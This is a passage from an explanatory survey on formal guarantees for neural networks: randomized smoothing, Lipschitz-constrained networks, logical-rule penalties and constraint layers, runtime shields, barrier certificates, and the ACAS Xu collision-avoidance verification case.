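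Raising σ raises the cap, but more noise hides more of the picture, so the network usually needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for a version that uses uniform noise and limits the sum of all the changes to 0.5. Certified accuracy was 10.2% without training on noisy images, about the same as guessing, and 69.8% with it.

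Running a network 100,000 times per image is also slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with an approximate calculation of how noise affects the output, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. Using fewer noisy copies is simpler but shrinks the certificates. With 200 copies and a 0.1% error level, no certificate can exceed about 1.8σ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 copies to certify a system that detects hostile network traffic. The system's accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than its certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to the cautious confidence limit. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the attacks were designed against a different model and the accuracy under attack excluded inputs that the system already got wrong.

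### Networks that cannot react sharply

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. As the previous section explained, a known L turns the gap between the top two scores into a guarantee. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the radius for Euclidean distance as

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

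With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the label can't change within a distance of 0.35.

Simple estimates of L are usually far too high. If each of ten layers can magnify changes threefold, multiplying their constants gives an estimate of 59,049, and the radius shrinks to 0.000006. A *Lipschitz-constrained network* avoids this by limiting every layer to a constant of 1. Many designs use weights that only rotate or reflect the layer's input. Such a layer preserves all distances, so multiplying the constants overestimates L only slightly.

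Keeping weights in this form makes training computationally demanding, and most of these networks have been small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with up to 2 billion parameters. They update the rotations directly, using an approximation that takes less computation, and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, they shift some of the signals by one position instead of taking the usual weighted averages over small patches. They proved that a single-channel filter of the usual kind preserves distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

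A network with a known constant still gets tiny certificates if the gaps between its scores are tiny, so training also has to widen those gaps. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies these networks to labelling every pixel of an image. It adjusts one number in the loss, the "temperature", to choose between higher accuracy and larger certificates.

### How accurate are certifiable networks?

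In the first table, an attacker may change every colour value by up to ε. All the CIFAR-10 networks except SortNet use the same type of seven-layer design, which reaches 91.3% accuracy with ordinary training. "Attacked" means accuracy under the strongest attacks tried.

| Images and ε | Training | Ordinary | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (Mao and colleagues) | 88.7% | 72.4% | 0 of 10 images |
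| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With a teacher (De Palma) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With a teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, improved version (Mao and colleagues) | 79.0% | 42.5% | 0 of 10 images |
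| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With a teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet, Lipschitz-constrained (Melis and colleagues) | 54.8% | not given | 40.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Adversarial (De Palma) | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0 of 500 images |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | With a teacher (De Palma) | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

In the second table, the limit is on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered image. All the figures are from Hu and colleagues, who do not report accuracy under attack.

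| Images and radius | Parameters | Ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 256 million | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The percentages in one table can't be compared with those in the other, because the tables limit the attacker differently. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 36 steps, which no row of the first table allows. The CIFAR-10 rows of the first table let an attacker change all 3,072 values of an image by at least two steps each, but changing them all by even one step is a Euclidean distance of 55/255, which is outside that radius.

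For the network with a teacher at 8/255, the attacked and certified figures are less than a point apart, so its robust accuracy is known to within a point, but that accuracy is poor. Its ordinary accuracy is 53.7%, 38 points below the same design with ordinary training and about 25 below the one with adversarial training. SortNet certifies more images at 8/255 than any of the others, but at 2/255 it certifies only 56.9%.

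### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

For some tasks, robustness provably requires a loss of accuracy. Suppose an object's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time, and faint patterns in its texture indicate it 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse the texture but not the shape. A classifier that uses only shape is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack. A classifier that reaches 99% has to follow the texture when the two disagree, so the attacker can make it wrong every time. No training method can achieve both 99% accuracy and robustness, because the extra accuracy comes from the texture, which the attacker controls.

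This argument probably explains little of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. People can't see a change of 2 steps out of 255 and would label the altered photographs just as well, so the photographs still contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On handwritten digits, almost no accuracy is lost at ε = 0.1. One method tested by Mao and colleagues reached 99.2% ordinary accuracy and 98.5% certified accuracy, compared with 99.5% ordinary accuracy for standard training.

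Nor does provability always require a flatter function. The function in the worked example can also be written with an extra ReLU:

$$f(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

For every x between −1 and 1, this has the same value as the original, with w = v = 1. But interval arithmetic now gives the outer ReLU a lowest value of 0, so it proves the exact minimum of 0.5. This is only one function, and it doesn't show that training can find a network for photographs that is provable without losing accuracy.

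Some recent gains also suggest that part of the loss of accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect training. Hu and colleagues added computer-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, which raised their 256-million-parameter network's ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. De Palma's teacher also improved both, but at ε = 8/255 it left certified accuracy almost unchanged, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation there. Kaulen and colleagues describe the trade-off as mostly unexplored for certified training with deterministic guarantees, so nobody knows how much of the present loss will remain.

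### Certificates for new inputs

Certified accuracy is an average over test images, but a Lipschitz-constrained network can also produce a certificate for each new image. This takes only one run of the network, so it is fast enough for a moving car, unlike a verifier that needs seconds or a vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the image. If the certified radius is too small, the car can slow down or wait for a clearer view of the sign.

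The validity of a certificate of this kind doesn't depend on the input distribution or on how engineers chose the training settings. If they apply a classifier trained on German signs to Chinese signs, its accuracy and its share of certified images may both fall, but each certificate it produces is still valid.

A certified label can still be wrong. The CIFAR-10 network with 85.0% ordinary and 73.2% certified accuracy is wrong about 15.0% of the images, and how many of those wrong answers also have certificates can't be worked out from those figures. The share of certified labels that are wrong could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the wrong answers have certificates, to 17%, if all of them do. Engineers have to measure it by counting the errors among certified images in a labelled test set, and the result holds only for similar images.

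The system would also have to use the fallback often. Even without an attacker, between 12% and 27% of test photographs would get no certificate at a radius of 36/255, depending on how many wrong answers have certificates.

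## How are logical rules built into a learned model?

A robustness proof shows that small changes to an image can't change its label, but engineers often need other kinds of guarantees. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) give the example of ACAS Xu, a set of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. When another aircraft is dangerously close, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Ordinary training labels can't easily express this rule, because each label gives a single right answer and the rule allows any of the four turns.

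Training can penalise violations of a logical rule, which makes the rule likely to hold but guarantees very little. Penalties are popular because they work with almost any network and many kinds of rule. To guarantee that the rule holds for every input in a stated set, engineers have to build it into the network's last layer or prove it after training.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training needs a number that falls gradually as the network improves, but a rule is simply true or false. A *differentiable logic* translates the rule into such a number. One of the first designed for neural networks was DL2, which Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, based on three translations:

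| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | penalty of A × penalty of B |

Negation needs no separate translation, because "not (a ≤ b)" means the same as "b < a". The penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds.

Let s be the total probability that the road-sign classifier gives to all speed-limit signs. The rule "s ≤ 0.05 or s ≥ 0.95" requires the classifier to be confident about whether a sign is a speed limit, but not about which speed limit it is. At s = 0.3, the two halves of the rule have penalties of 0.25 and 0.65, and the penalty for the whole rule is their product, about 0.16. Lowering s to 0.05 reduces the whole penalty to zero.

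Fischer and colleagues used a rule like this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as people and trees. They kept the labels for only a fifth of the images and applied the penalty to unlabelled ones. The share of test images for which the model's predictions obeyed the rule rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%.

One weakness of DL2 is that the penalty depends on the rule's wording. If A has a penalty of 0.5, "A and A" has a penalty of 1 and "A or A" has 0.25, although all three mean the same. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids this with a *semantic loss*, which is the same for any two rules that allow the same outputs. It treats each output as an independent coin flip, weighted by the model's probability for that output, and calculates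 the chance that the flips satisfy the rule. The loss is minus the logarithm of that chance.

Suppose a network gives "stop" a probability of 0.8 and "priority road" 0.3, and exactly one of the labels must apply. The rule holds if the first flip succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. At probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it falls to 0.10. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, so the loss rewards a confident prediction whether or not it is correct.

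With n labels, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to add up. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results across combinations. For some rules, finding an efficient circuit is provably hard.

### What penalties achieve

The table compares the same kind of network with and without a penalty. For paths and rankings, "accuracy" is the share of answers that were entirely right.

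| Task and rule | Source | Accuracy, without → with | Rule obeyed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: a car must score higher as "truck" than as "dog" | Fischer and colleagues | 91.9% → 89.0% | 50.5% → 99.4% |
| Clothing photographs: scores must not change faster than a set rate | Fischer and colleagues | 92.8% → 81.1% | 0% → 98.6% |
| Handwritten digits: no output may move by more than 0.05 if pixels move by up to 0.3 | Flinkow and colleagues | 99.3% → 97.0% | 0.5% → 92.4% |
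| Shortest route in a small grid: the answer must be a connected path | Xu and colleagues | 5.6% → 28.5% | 7.0% → 69.9% |
| Ranking four kinds of sushi: the answer must be a valid ranking | Xu and colleagues | 1.0% → 13.6% | 2.7% → 55.3% |

The first three rules cover every image in a small region around each test image. "Obeyed" means only that nobody found a violation in that region. Training a model to follow such a rule works like adversarial training, except that the attack searches for violations of the rule. Fischer and colleagues report that this makes training about ten times slower.

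The penalties reduced accuracy on the image tasks, where the networks had already learned most of what they needed from the labels. The penalties raised accuracy on the path and ranking tasks because the rule supplied information that the networks had failed to learn from about a thousand to a few thousand examples. Even with the penalty, 30% of the predicted paths were not valid.

Flinkow and colleagues also trained a small controller for a gliding drone. One rule says that if the drone is just above its intended line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the controller must make it pitch up. With ordinary training, the controller broke this rule in every test. With a DL2 penalty, it satisfied the rule on all random inputs and on 95% of inputs chosen by an attack, but its typical error rose from about 3% to 10% of its output range. The ordinarily trained controller satisfied another rule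 on 97% of random inputs but only 34% of inputs chosen by an attack, so random tests alone would have made it look far more reliable than it was.

### Why a small penalty guarantees nothing

The training penalty is an average over particular inputs. An average of 0.001 could mean that every input breaks the rule by 0.001, or that one in a million breaks it by 1,000. Even an average of exactly zero covers only the inputs that the program checked.

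*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with a function that had to stay out of forbidden regions for inputs between −2 and 2. The training data were 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2. A network trained without a penalty for breaking the rule violated it by up to 3.16 on test points, averaged over five runs. A network trained with the penalty did no better, at 3.70.

Searching for violations during training helps only if the search is good. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with several logics, then tested them with adversarial attacks and a complete verifier. One rule, for photographs of clothes and shoes, was that no footwear label may score higher than the correct label for a piece of clothing, and vice versa. The other, for pictures of a die, was that the network must report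 exactly one of each pair of opposite faces as visible. Both rules had to hold for every image within a small distance of a test image.

| Rule | Penalty | Accuracy | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Verifier found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and shoes | None | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 79.2% |
| Clothes and shoes | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| Clothes and shoes | New logic | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 0.8% |
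| Die | None | 83.8% | 25.6% | 6.2% | 88.2% |
| Die | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 90.3% |
| Die | New logic | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 79.4% |

(The verifier ran out of time on the rest. The last column is calculated from the other results.)

For the die and DL2, the attack failed on 90% of images, but the verifier found violations for 90%. A likely reason is that DL2's penalty is flat at zero wherever the rule holds, so the attack has no gradient to follow, as with the defences that hide gradients. The original DL2 search avoided this flat region by minimising the penalty of the opposite rule. The verifier checked only a random subset of the test images, but that can't explain so large a gap.

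The new logic, *Quantitative Linear Logic*, lets the penalty go below zero when a rule holds by a comfortable margin, so the penalty never goes flat. It gave the most proofs for both rules, though 15% for the die is still poor and the results varied widely between training runs. No theorem links a low penalty to a satisfied rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) describes the *sound* loss that is still missing, for which a low value would guarantee the rule. A network that satisfies the rule should also get a low loss.

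### Layers that can't break the rule

Engineers can add a final layer that cannot produce forbidden outputs, instead of only discouraging them. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that gives every forbidden combination of labels a probability of zero and rescales the rest. In the example with two labels, "both" and "neither" are set to zero, so the network can no longer output them. "Only stop" has a probability of 0.56 and "only priority road" has 0.06, and dividing each by their total, 0.62, gives 90% and 10%.

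In a test of finding the cheapest route across maps from the video game *Warcraft II*, an ordinary network produced a valid path for 56.9% of the maps, and adding a semantic loss raised this only to 61.2%. With the new layer, every path was valid. The layer also raised the share of exactly right answers to 78.2%, from 55.0% for the ordinary network and 59.4% with the semantic loss. The layer uses the same kind of circuit as semantic loss, so it becomes impractical when the circuit for a rule is too large.

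When the outputs are numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, a layer can move a forbidden output to the edge of the allowed region. For one linear rule a·f ≤ b on the raw output f, the corrected output is

$$P(f) = f - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max(a\cdot f - b,\ 0)$$

If the rule is that the second output may not exceed the first, this formula changes (3, 5) to (4, 4) and leaves (5, 3) unchanged. HardNet extends the formula to several rules at once, with limits that may depend on the input. The rules must be linear in the outputs, compatible with each other and independent, and they can restrict no more combinations of outputs than the network has outputs. Min and Azizan proved that a large enough network with this layer can still approximate any function that obeys the rules.

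They also simulated a wheeled vehicle steering around two obstacles, with a safety rule that limited its controls at each moment. The objective penalized both distance from the target and control effort.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
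| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

HardNet's cost was 8% higher than the penalty method's, which seems worth it for a guarantee on a vehicle that must not hit anything. But the safety rule came from known equations for how the vehicle moves, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those equations are.

Newer layers handle other kinds of rule. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) combines linear conditions with "and" and "or", so a rule can require a predicted route to pass on one side of an obstacle or the other. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved limits by correcting the output in repeated small steps. Under certain mathematical conditions, the result satisfies the rule to any chosen tolerance. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists several more layers, most of them published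 in 2025 or 2026.

These layers can make training harder. The formula above turns both (3, 5) and (2, 6) into (4, 4), so training doesn't distinguish between them, even though (3, 5) is closer to obeying the rule. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how training converges when a layer changes the raw output a lot.

### Training against a rule, then proving it

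Engineers can also train a network with a penalty for breaking a rule, then use a verifier to try to prove that the network always follows it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data, retrain the network and try again. This loop may never finish, because the retrained network can break the rule on a different input or the verifier can run out of time. If it does finish, the proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so a badly designed penalty wastes time but doesn't make a false rule look proved.

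The training penalty and the proof should concern the same rule, which is hard to ensure if people write the rule separately for each tool. *Vehicle* (2024) describes a language in which they write it once. Vehicle translates the rule into a penalty for training, a query for a verifier and a statement for a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof.

Vehicle also handles unit conversion. A network usually receives rescaled numbers, so a rule about metres has to become a rule about values in a range such as 0 to 1. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the "embedding gap". A mistake in the conversion would produce a valid proof about the wrong inputs. In Vehicle, engineers state the rule in metres and include the conversion in the specification.

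Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, used Vehicle for a simplified model of a car in a crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's position, s and s′, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, v. For all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, it must satisfy

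$$|v + 2s - s'| < 1.25$$

With s = 1 and s′ = 0.5, v can be anything between −2.75 and −0.25, so the network must push the car back towards the middle, but the rule doesn't fix how hard. A verifier can check this rule because it involves only the network's inputs and outputs. The proof assistant then shows that any controller that satisfies the rule keeps the car on the road forever, provided the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four proof assistants, and a similar one for a medical device whose state changes continuously.

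These tools can't handle every rule. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions on the outputs, according to Daggitt and colleagues. The drone's training method needs a fixed lower and upper limit for each input, so it can't exactly express "above the line", which depends on two coordinates together.

### Rules about what a camera sees

Rules are easiest to write when the inputs already have a meaning, such as distance or speed. Nobody has a formula for what a stop sign looks like in a camera image, so engineers usually write the rule about a classifier's output instead, such as "if the classifier reports a stop sign, the car brakes". They may well be able to prove that the car follows this rule. But the rule requires nothing when the classifier misses a sign, so if it misses one stop sign in 1,000, the car can drive through one in 1,000 without breaking the rule.

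A model can also obey a rule and still be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tested their layer on 12 datasets whose labels form a hierarchy, so that anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". Every answer obeyed the hierarchy, but the share of answers with every label right ranged from 86% on a set of medical images down to 2% on a set about gene functions. Although getting every label right is a strict standard when there are hundreds of them, the range shows that obeying the hierarchy is little evidence that an answer is correct.

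A rule that links several outputs can expose some mistakes. If a classifier reports seeing both the 1 and the 6 on a die, at least one report is wrong, because those faces are on opposite sides and can't be seen together. But if the die shows 6, 2 and 3 and the classifier reports 1, 2 and 3, the answer is wrong but breaks no rule.

The claim that logic makes learning safe is therefore most convincing for controllers with a few well-understood inputs. It is much weaker for perception, and *Science of Safe AI* lists vision systems among the components that are difficult to verify formally. Suppose the car in the crosswind had to estimate its position from a camera. The proof would require every estimate to be within 0.25 of the true position, and the evidence for that would probably come from a test set. If 10,000 independent test images produced no larger error, the rate of larger errors could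 still, by the rule of three, be as high as three in 10,000. At ten images a second, that would be an average of three larger errors about every 17 minutes.

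## How can a system be guaranteed safe when its learned part is not?

A system can be safe even if its learned controller is not, as long as a simpler component can override that controller. Engineers can then use a network of any size for most decisions and formally verify only the simpler component. The proof still holds after the network is retrained.

### A clipped steering command

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the middle of a road whose edges are at x = 1 and x = −1. At each time step, a network chooses a steering correction u, and the vehicle moves to

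$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9x + u$$

If the network always chooses u = 0.2, a vehicle that starts in the middle leaves the road on the seventh step. Now add a *shield*, a component that checks the network's actions while it runs and replaces unsafe ones. This shield clips u to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, so a command of 0.2 becomes 0.1. While the vehicle is on the road, |x| is at most 1, and therefore

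$$|0.9x + u| \le 0.9 + 0.1 = 1$$

The vehicle is still on the road one step later, and the same argument applies to every step after that. The proof doesn't depend on what the network outputs, so it holds even if the outputs are random numbers.

The clip is stricter than necessary. A more permissive shield would allow any u that keeps |0.9x + u| at or below 1, which at x = 0.5 means corrections of up to 0.55 to the same side. But this shield needs a measurement of x, unlike the fixed clip. If the position sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the permissive shield needs a margin of 0.09 at each end of the range. *Science of Safe AI*, a workshop report, describes this as the general weakness of run-time monitoring, since a monitor has no ground truth to compare its readings with. Both shields also depend on an accurate equation of motion. A crosswind that adds up to 0.05 per step could push a vehicle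 off the road even with the fixed clip.

Some designs keep a complete backup controller ready. In the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a switch lets a complex controller act only if a simple, verified backup could still recover afterwards. In the road example, the backup could always choose u = 0, which moves the vehicle back towards the middle from any position. The switch would accept the network's correction if it keeps the vehicle on the road and otherwise use the backup's correction. Engineers have to verify the switch and the backup but not the complex controller.

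### Barrier certificates

The steering proof is a simple case of a *barrier certificate*, a function B whose properties prove that a system starting in a safe region never reaches an unsafe one. Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.5 of the middle. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets the three conditions for a certificate:

1. **Start.** B is zero or negative in every starting state. Here it is at most −0.5.
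2. **Danger.** B is positive in every unsafe state. Here every position off the road has |x| above 1.
3. **Step.** If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step, whatever permitted action the controller takes. The inequality above proves this.

B starts at or below zero and the step condition keeps it there, so the vehicle never reaches a state where B is positive. The condition covers only one step, but it gives a guarantee with no time limit. For a system that moves continuously, a common version of the condition requires B to be falling whenever it equals zero.

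The shield keeps the vehicle on the road but doesn't guarantee that it returns to the middle. If the network always chooses 0.1, the vehicle creeps towards the edge without ever crossing it. To prove that a system settles at a target, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. If the shield limited |u| to 5% of |x|, then |x| would be a Lyapunov function, because it would shrink by at least 5% per step.

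### Shields that look ahead

A shield often has to act long before anything looks wrong. For example, it has to brake a car heading for a cliff while the cliff is still far away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes such shields for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

In one example, the program controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to save energy. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. The shield prevents the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the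 level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before the valve can reopen.

Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits automatically by treating control as a game against the environment, which may do anything that a simplified model of the tank allows. The calculation starts with every state that obeys the rules. It removes any state from which the environment could force the tank out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state. The game for the tank has 602 states, and calculating the shield took less than a second.

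Another experiment used a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed, even early in training, while the car without one was still crashing at the end. In all the experiments, the shielded programs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned faster. A shield that corrects actions has to stay on after training, because a program may never learn to avoid an action that the shield always replaced.

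The experiment with the submarine video game *Seaquest* shows how much a shield can depend on accurate inputs. The learning program received only the images on the screen, but the shield, which made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, got its inputs directly from the game simulator. A shield for a real vehicle would need sensors to get this kind of information, and if one of them is a camera with a learned classifier, the guarantee again depends on a network.

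Newer tools automate more of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that generates the model of a simulated grid world with a single command and calculates the shield once, before training. In one such world, the agent walks on slippery ground next to lava, where even a sensible step can go wrong by chance. The shield uses the probability that the agent will ever touch the lava, and the user sets a threshold for tolerable risk.

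### Learning a certificate, then checking it

B was easy to guess for the road, but for a more complex machine, researchers often train a second network as B. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop, much like the one for logical rules. The program trains B to meet the three conditions at sampled states, then a verifier searches the whole state space for a violation, and any counterexample can go back into the training samples.

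Suppose the first attempt in the road example is B(x) = |x| − 0.7. It meets the start and danger conditions, but the verifier finds that a vehicle at x = 0.7 with u = 0.1 moves to 0.73, where B is positive. Training on this counterexample pushes the boundary outwards. With the clip at 0.1, only a boundary at exactly 1 works, and training would almost never hit it. If engineers tighten the clip to 0.08, any boundary from 0.8 to 1 works. Leaving slack in the design therefore makes the proof much easier to find.

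Verifying the step condition is harder than checking a network by itself, because the condition combines B, the controller and the machine's motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that, for systems that move continuously, nobody had verified learned certificates for controllers beyond simple linear ones. In similar settings, other work on guarantees without a time limit had handled networks of at most 30 units.

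*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with systems subject to random noise, where a certificate proves a minimum probability of success instead of certainty. Its method found certificates for a standard model of random growth with three to five variables, for which an earlier method had found none. Five variables is its present limit. Ordinary training on samples was not enough in any of the case studies, because the certificate it produced still broke a condition at one or more sampled states.

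*Set-Based Training* removes the loop. It calculates the loss over whole sets of states, much as interval bound propagation does for images, so a loss of zero proves all three conditions at once. This approach outperformed earlier methods on most benchmarks, particularly for systems with many variables.

### How aircraft networks with proven properties could still cause collisions

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known case of engineers proving the wrong thing about a network. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five possible values of the previous advice and nine values of the time until the two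 aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite number of simulations can't rule out bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore checked ten properties of the networks. It proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. These proofs took 7.8 hours in total. A proof about one network's behaviour in another situation took 50 hours.

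One property required a particular network to either repeat the previous advice or output "clear of conflict" when that advice was a weak left turn and the vertical separation was large. The verifier found a counterexample, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The verifier ran out of time before deciding another property. Verifiers have since become far faster. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed only 116 seconds for each of these problems, and by 2025 the leading tool solved all of them.

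But none of the ten properties was that the aircraft don't collide. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work, and Bak and Tran (2022) took it up in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the *closed loop*, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the new positions become the network's next input. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a "collision" as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

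Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. They rounded the positions, speeds and angles before running the networks so that the number of cases would be finite.

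The search usually found a path to a collision in under a minute. Rounding could have caused false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but it was already too late to avoid a collision. A second case is more worrying, because the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice flipped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. This happened just as the angle to the intruder wrapped around from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the flip.

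They did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounding. The proof took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision.

Random testing could easily have missed the risk of collision. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was shrinking. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so at least 93 of them contained none. When the aircraft were already at the same altitude, the average was about 17, but all of those collisions involved aircraft flying below 453 feet per second, while the backwards search found one at 882.

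The 2017 proofs were correct, but each covers only a single piece of advice. Suppose a network alternates between advising strong left and strong right turns while an intruder approaches head-on. Each piece of advice satisfies the rule that forbids "clear of conflict", yet the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. Collision avoidance depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how far an aircraft can turn in the time available. Proving a property of each piece of advice is enough only if that property implies the step condition of a barrier certificate, so that a safe state always leads to another safe state.

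### Deriving the right property

Teuber and colleagues obtain such a property from an existing safety proof. They start with a *control envelope*, a set of permitted actions for each state that has already been proved safe for unlimited time. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only under conditions that prevent a crash. A program then turns the envelope into a formula that defines which actions are allowed in each state.

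Engineers can use this formula as a shield that checks each action, or they can avoid needing a shield by proving in advance that the network's outputs always satisfy it. The formula usually involves products of variables such as speed and time, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks it into simpler questions.

They applied the tool to networks for a vertical version of the aircraft system, which tells pilots to climb or descend. The system has one network for each previous piece of advice, and they checked eight of these for intruders in level flight, ignoring "clear of conflict" advice. The tool proved two networks safe, in 17 and 21 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours on each to map every region where the advice could lead to a collision. The number of regions per network ranged from about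 5,300 to 49,000. In one example, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The two networks that were safe for intruders in level flight had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

The same study includes an airship controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. The danger came from unlikely gusts of wind, and the researchers noticed it only through verification. The largest network they verified had 270 ReLUs.

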